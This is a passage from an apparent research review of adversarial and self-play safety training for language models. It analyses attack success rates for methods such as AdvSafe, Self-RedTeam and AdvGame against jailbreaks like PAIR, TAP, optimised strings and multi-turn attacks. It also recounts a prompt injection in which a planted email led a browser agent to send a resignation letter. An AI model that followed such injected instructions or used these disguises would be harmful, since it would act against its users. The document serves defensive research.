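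In a controlled experiment, the researchers compared three attackers for training a smaller GPT-5-series model. The first was a frozen model instructed to attack, the second was the same frozen model with the chance to test its drafts, and the third learned through self-play. They measured the defender's robustness on tests it hadn't trained on, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. This agrees with AdvGame's frozen-attacker result, but for a different kind of attack and a reasoning defender.

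The attacker and defender also seemed to compete during training. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was accumulating skill, not just exploiting the defender's latest weakness. An attacker trained against a defender that wasn't learning did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to settle on one strategy.

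But self-play with a single defender often led to narrow attacks, as it did in AdvGRPO, so the researchers used many defenders, each robust to different attacks. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine models with fixed weights, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's specific weaknesses. Liu and colleagues credit the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks to an opponent that keeps changing. *GPT-Red* suggests that several different opponents can work too, even if none of them changes.

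OpenAI trained the full version of GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main GPT-5-series models. It then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had written. AdvSafe similarly separates finding attacks from training on them, but GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker, and GPT-5.6's training didn't include written explanations. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments because the models are private. A defender that has learned to ignore instructions in an email may not have learned to recognise a harmful request in a story.

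### Training two models to cooperate

In DuoGuard, the defender is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues describe training this classifier and an attack generator against each other, so the method improves the filter around a chat model and not the model itself.

WaltzRL, the method in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), trains two models to cooperate instead of compete. One model talks to the user, and the other reads its draft answer and can give feedback before the user sees it. The feedback model earns a reward when its advice improves the answer, so both models gain from the same outcome. Neither has a zero-sum attacker's incentive to provoke any kind of bad answer. However, neither model invents new attacks, so the defender's practice is only as varied as the prompts the researchers supply.

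Even before training, the exchange between the two models reduced both harmful answers and over-refusals, but the feedback model intervened too often. Reinforcement learning reduced both kinds of error further and made the feedback model intervene less often.

The most informative comparison in *The Alignment Waltz* replaced the feedback model with verdicts that were always correct but gave no explanation. Each verdict was a standard sentence based on the draft answer's true label, unsafe or needlessly refused. The talking model did worse with these verdicts than with the trained model's detailed feedback. Detail mattered most when the talking model had refused a harmless request and had to switch to helping. This matches the SInternal result, in which critiques taught a model much more than verdicts did, and extends the benefit of explanation to over-refusal, which AdvSafe's tests leave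 out.

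## Attacks that were not in the training data

Most of the results so far come from prompts that resemble the ones a model trained on, but two groups make broader claims. Shen and colleagues say that AdvSafe "generalizes beyond seen attack patterns", and Liu and colleagues say that self-play teaches defences that aren't tied to particular attack formats. Whether the evidence supports these claims depends on how each test attack differed from the training attacks, because a model that resists one kind of new attack may fail against another.

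### What can be new about an attack

The table takes the request for a phishing email inside a novel and changes one thing at a time.

| What is new | In the phishing example | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The novel hides a different fraud | AdvSafe and the co-trained models |
| The search procedure | A different attacker model looks for a story that works | AdvSafe, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame |
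| The form of the prompt | The request carries a string of tokens that no person would write | AdvSafe, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame |
| The number of turns | The email takes shape over several messages, each harmless alone | Self-RedTeam |
| The attacker's access | The attacker tries stories on the defended model until one works | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, and probably AdvSafe's own agent |
| The author of the instruction | The user asks an agent to sort an inbox, and an email in it tells the agent to write to the bank's customers | OpenAI's browser agent |

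An attack can be new in one respect and familiar in the rest, so the label "unseen" says little without these details.

### AdvSafe against outside attacks

Shen and colleagues tested their main student, the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillate, against five attacks using HarmBench's requests. They call four of the attacks out-of-distribution. These are human-written jailbreak templates, two automated methods in which an attacker model rewrites the request (PAIR and its branching variant, TAP), and a search for optimised strings (GCG). The fifth uses the agent that wrote AdvSafe's training attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

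| Attack | Before training | After AdvSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Templates written by people | 39.88 | 0.40 |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 38.75 | 1.25 |
| Branching rewriting (TAP) | 42.50 | 1.25 |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 29.75 | 1.25 |
| AdvSafe's own agent | 72.75 | 18.00 |

The outside attacks almost stopped working. If each rate covers 400 requests, 1.25% is five harmful answers, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.9%. (The rates for human templates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 400, so that test probably used several templates for each request.)

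Of the four outside attacks, only the optimised strings are a new form of prompt. The other three resemble the training attacks. Jailbreaks that people write often rely on personas, and role-play was one of the strategies AdvSafe's agent could look up. PAIR and TAP search in much the same way as that agent. Some of HarmBench's requests may also be among AdvSafe's seeds. These three attacks therefore mainly test whether the student resists familiar disguises that a different procedure found.

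The outside attacks also weren't aimed at the student. According to the paper's appendix, Shen and colleagues prepared them on the undefended distillate and reused them on the trained one. Let $S(x;\theta)$ be the chance that prompt $x$ gets a harmful answer from a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training. A transferred attack uses the prompt that works best on the old weights, $x_0 = \arg\max_x S(x;\theta_0)$, and then

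$$S(x_0;\theta)\;\le\;\max_x S(x;\theta).$$

This test measures the left side. The right side is what an attacker with access to the trained model could reach with an unlimited search, and it can be large even when the left side is tiny. The comparison in the table is also uneven, because the "before" column uses attacks built for the model being tested, while the "after" column uses attacks built for its predecessor. Any retraining that changed the model enough might have caused some of the fall.

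The searches were also short, with 50 steps for the string search and three rounds per request for PAIR. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote the prompts for both PAIR and TAP and also judged them, and during the search it received at most 150 tokens of each reply. AdvSafe's training traces average 205 tokens, so 150 tokens can end before a reasoning model's answer begins. The attacker may often have revised its prompts based on an unfinished trace.

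Paulus and colleagues ran the same kind of string search with HarmBench's default settings, and it succeeded 61.6% of the time against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 29.75% against the undefended distillate in the AdvSafe test. Because the two models differ, this is only slight evidence that the AdvSafe attacks were weak.

### The most familiar attack did best

AdvSafe's own agent succeeded against AdvSafe's student 18.00% of the time, about 14 times as often as PAIR, TAP or the strings, even though all of the student's training prompts came from that agent and its toolbox of strategies.

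The likely reason is that the agent could adapt to the student's replies. The appendix describes this test as part of the transfer phase, but the average number of tries rose from 4.86 on the undefended model to 9.08 on the trained one, which could hardly have happened unless the agent was querying each model directly. If Shen and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, it was also a much stronger attacker than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. How hard and how freely an attacker can search seems to matter more here than whether the student was trained on its methods.

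The agent had at most ten tries per request, half the initial budget for building the training data. A success rate means little without such a limit. If each try had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 2\%$, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten tries, 33% in twenty, and 87% in a hundred. Real tries aren't independent, because the agent learns from its failures, which helps it, and some requests may fail however often it tries. But nothing suggests that the success rate stops rising at 18%.

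Shen and colleagues take the near-doubling of tries as a sign that the student is harder to attack. It is, but the size of the effect depends on how they counted. If a failed search counts as ten tries, successful searches took about 4.9 tries on average, up from 2.9, and most of the rise in the overall average comes from the failures. If the average covers only successful searches, most successes came close to the limit, and a longer search would probably have found many more.

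These attack results cover only the 7-billion-parameter model, which ended up the safest of the four R1 distillates. The 14-billion-parameter model did much worse on HarmBench's plain requests and might also have done much worse against these attacks.

### Why plain requests look worse than attacks

AdvSafe's student gave harmful responses to 14.25% of HarmBench's plain requests, but to only 1.25% of HarmBench requests modified with PAIR, TAP or optimised strings. AdvSafe may have taught the student to spot disguises better than harm, since every prompt in its training data is disguised.

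However, the undefended model shows the same pattern. It gave harmful responses to 79.75% of the plain requests and to between 29.75% and 42.50% of the automated attacks. AdvSafe's agent reached only 72.75% with up to ten tries. An attacker who can send any prompt can send the plain request, so a competent attack should never do worse than that request if both are judged by the same standard. Something other than AdvSafe's training must be lowering the attack rates.

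The most likely cause is the scoring. Llama Guard judged the responses to plain requests, reading both the trace and the answer. Shen and colleagues don't name a separate judge for the attacks, but they ran the outside attacks in HarmBench's framework, which has its own classifier. If that classifier judged the attacks, it could have passed a response with a harmful trace and a vague answer that Llama Guard would have failed. A weak attacker model can also reword a request so much that the reply no longer contains the original harm.

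A change in scoring probably can't explain the whole gap. The undefended model had 319 failures on the plain requests and between 119 and 170 under the automated attacks, which is 37% to 53% as many. If the scoring change had reduced failures by the same proportion for both models, the trained model's 57 plain failures would have fallen to between 21 and 30 under attack, but it had only five. Either the trained model resists disguised requests better, or the attacks became much less effective when they were transferred from one model to the other.

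Results under a single judge help to choose between these. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard judged harmful for four of AdvSafe's eight students. Only WildJailbreak's prompts are disguised.

| Student after AdvSafe | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillate, 7B | 14.25 | 6.07 | 1.92 | 4.40 |
| R1 distillate, 8B (Llama) | 34.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
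| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.00 | 1.92 | 0.19 | 14.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.65 |

Six of the eight students gave harmful responses more often to WildJailbreak's disguised prompts than to the plain requests in either StrongREJECT or AdvBench. We would expect WildJailbreak to have the lowest rates if the students detected disguise better than harm. HarmBench was the exception among the plain sets, with the highest rate for all eight students. The Llama distillate refused nearly everything in the other two plain sets but failed on a third of HarmBench.

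The puzzle seems to be mostly about HarmBench and its scoring. One possible explanation is that a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material, which a student trained to look for danger has little reason to refuse. This is a guess, because Shen and colleagues don't break down their results by type of request. Running the plain requests through the same framework and judge as the attacks would show how much of the gap comes from scoring.

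### Optimised strings

The optimised strings look least like AdvSafe's training data, and Shen and colleagues treat them as the hardest test of generalisation. They also tested the strings on models trained with other methods.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.75 | 119 |
| SafePath | 29.50 | 118 |
| ThinkSafe | 4.00 | 16 |
| DirectRefusal | 3.75 | 15 |
| AdvSafe | 1.25 | 5 |

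The AdvSafe paper concludes that reasoning about harmful intent helps AdvSafe handle new kinds of attack. But AdvSafe beats DirectRefusal by only ten prompts. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. DirectRefusal, which explains nothing, achieves 26 of AdvSafe's 28.5 points of improvement. ThinkSafe does about as well, and its student learns to refuse without being given explanations of how attacks are disguised. So understanding how attacks work can't be necessary for this result.

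SafePath's failure suggests another explanation. The search tunes each string to the exact weights of the undefended model, so a string may stop working once training has changed those weights enough. SafePath trained briefly at a low learning rate, and the strings still worked almost perfectly on the resulting model. The three methods that did well all trained for longer and at a higher rate. This pattern fits that explanation, although SafePath also did little for safety on other tests. Telling the explanations apart would require new strings built for each trained model.

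### Attacks run on the defended model

Paulus and colleagues ran such a test on AdvGame's defenders and on models trained with Self-RedTeam. They applied PAIR, TAP and the string search directly to each trained model, with HarmBench's default settings. They also had AdvGame's trained attacker write ten prompts for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The table gives attack success rates in percent, which are consistent with a test set of 320 requests.

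| Model | PAIR | TAP | Optimised strings | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

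PAIR and TAP, two readable attacks that AdvGame's defenders had not seen in training, succeeded between 7% and 13% of the time, roughly a quarter to a sixth of the rate on the untrained models. This is the best result in the report so far for attacks that are both unfamiliar and adaptive.

When attacked with strings built for them, the two AdvGame defenders and the two Self-RedTeam models all gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time, and the differences between the methods could be due to chance. Both methods improved on the untrained models, but AdvGame's large advantage on readable attacks did not extend to strings. Resistance to readable attacks therefore carried over only partly to strings.

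Paulus and colleagues say openly that they trained for readable attacks only. They suggest leaving the strings to a separate filter based on perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. If a language model typically gives each token of a prompt a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it gives each one a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000, and the filter can reject the prompt before the defender sees it. This is a sensible division of work, but the threshold has to let through honest prompts that also look odd, such as pasted error messages. It would also do nothing against the readable attacks that still succeed.

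AdvGame's own attacker had success rates of 11.3% and 9.7% against the AdvGame defenders, without reading any replies. These rates were close to those of PAIR and TAP, search methods that the defenders had not been trained against. As with AdvSafe, training against a particular attacker didn't make that attacker unusually easy to stop. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the attacker had ten tries per request and the search methods have their own budgets.

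Models appear safer when tested on ready-made attacks. HarmBench includes a set of prompts prepared against 22 other models, and AdvGame's Qwen defender failed on 4.7% of them, a fifth of its failure rate against new strings. The Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam failed on 16.8% of ready-made attacks, compared with 37.2% under PAIR.

Results also depend on who runs the adaptive test. Liu and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time against their trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, half the rate that Paulus and colleagues found for the same model. The rates for the untrained model also differ, at 30.5% and 45.0%, so the second test either used a stronger attack or counted more responses as successes. Training reduced the success rate by 39% relative to the untrained model in the first test, but by only 17% in the second. A stronger attack seems to have removed much of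 the benefit of training.

Independent researchers who have built attacks for specific published defences have often broken them, including some that had looked almost unbeatable in their creators' own tests.

### Attacks over several turns

Self-RedTeam's game lasts one exchange, but Liu and colleagues also tested their models in multi-turn conversations using X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans an attack and another model carries it out. X-Teaming drew up ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and each plan ran over three turns. The table's other columns show the single-message attacks PAIR and AutoDAN, the latter an optimisation method that keeps its prompts readable. All figures are attack success rates in percent, before and after training.

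| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.0 → 62.0 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 → 80.0 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 → 66.0 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as strong robustness to single-turn and multi-turn attacks, with an average relative improvement of 31.3%. However, success rates fell by an average of 38% for single-turn attacks and only 17% for multi-turn attacks, which still succeeded between 62% and 80% of the time after training. With 50 requests, the multi-turn drops for the two larger models amount to four and five requests, which is well within chance. Only the smallest model clearly improved against multi-turn attacks.

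Ten plans for each request help to explain why the rates are so high, if one working plan was enough for a success. But the models had also never practised the skill this test requires. A defender in Self-RedTeam learns to estimate the probability of harm from a single prompt, $P(\text{harm}\mid x)$. In a conversation it needs

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t),$$

which depends on every earlier message $x$ and on its own earlier answers $y$. In the phishing example, two messages about a crime novel are what thousands of honest writers might send, and the model should help with both. The danger depends on what the answers add up to, and no single message need show it.

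The fourth part of threat comprehension, basing the answer on that understanding, is harder in a multi-turn attack than for a single prompt because the model has to stop helping partway through something it was right to begin. In AdvSafe's training data, the right time to refuse is always the first reply. RECAP comes closer, since it trains a model to reach a safe answer from a bad start, but that start is a passage of reasoning, not an answer the user has already read.

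AdvSafe has no results on attacks that take place over several turns of conversation. Its paper counts the agent's "turns", but each is a separate attempt, and the target sees only the latest prompt. Shen and colleagues report no test in which the student has to follow a conversation, so their tests leave out one of the more dangerous kinds of attack.

### Instructions in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is honest, and the hostile instruction in an email or web page may look harmless. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

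Nobody would refuse to write a resignation letter on safety grounds. A model that asks only what harm the text could do, and how the text hides it, might find nothing wrong here. What gives the attack away is that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. If $u$ is the user's instruction, $d$ the document and $d'$ the same document with an injected instruction, a secure agent should choose its actions $a$ so that

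$$p_\theta(a\mid u, d') \approx p_\theta(a\mid u, d).$$

The agent shouldn't ignore the document altogether, because documents often contain facts that should change what it does, such as a new date for a meeting. Sometimes the user even wants the agent to follow instructions in an email, for example one from a colleague. The agent therefore has to work out which parts of the text the user would want it to act on, and an attacker may have written the text to mislead it about that.

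The right response to an injected instruction also differs. AdvSafe's student learns to refuse, but an agent should ignore the instruction and finish the user's task. Refusing would let anyone who can email the agent stop it from working. GPT-Red's defender learns to keep working, which AdvSafe's examples can't teach.

OpenAI has applied automated attackers to Atlas, its web browser, where ChatGPT in agent mode views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company uses reinforcement learning to find exploits and patch them before anyone uses them in the wild. According to ITPro, the attacker learns from its own successes and failures, and OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. eWeek adds that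 the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that OpenAI trained the latest update to Atlas directly on attacks like the resignation letter.

This is closer to co-training than to AdvSafe, since the defender keeps facing attacks that beat its current version. A method is no longer unseen once the automated attacker finds it, because the next version of the agent trains on it. The remaining risk comes from methods that outsiders find first and from the delay between a discovery and the update that follows. The demonstration is good evidence that the loop finds serious attacks before release, but it doesn't show how often the updated agent still fails. Measuring that would require new attacks on the updated agent.

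OpenAI doesn't claim that the loop will end prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that agent mode gives attackers more to aim at. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser and warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks. The comparison with scams is apt because people who understand how fraud works can still fall for an unfamiliar version of it.

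Research on defences against prompt injection shows the same pattern as research on jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues describe SecAlign, a preference-training method, as a breakthrough that cut the success rates of several attacks to near zero while preserving the model's usefulness. But most tests of these defences still use fixed, handwritten attacks. Paulus and colleagues also report that guard models, which screen text before the main model acts on it, tend to struggle with simple changes to an attack.

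### Explanations on larger models

OpenAI's accounts of Atlas and GPT-5.6 describe training against attacks, while AdvSafe differs by training on explanations of attacks. The two approaches haven't been tested at the same scale, and AdvSafe's largest student model has 14 billion parameters. Deliberative alignment is the most similar large-scale method, but it teaches policies rather than how attacks work.

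AdvSafe might also be harder to apply to a strong model, because it needs attacks that beat the teacher. These were easy to find against DeepSeek-V3.2, but Claude Fable 5 was far harder to break in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Against a teacher like that, the search would take far longer and might fail on most seeds. Consistent with Shen and colleagues' argument, the successful attacks would be more worth explaining, but there would be fewer of them, probably concentrated on the teacher's remaining weaknesses.
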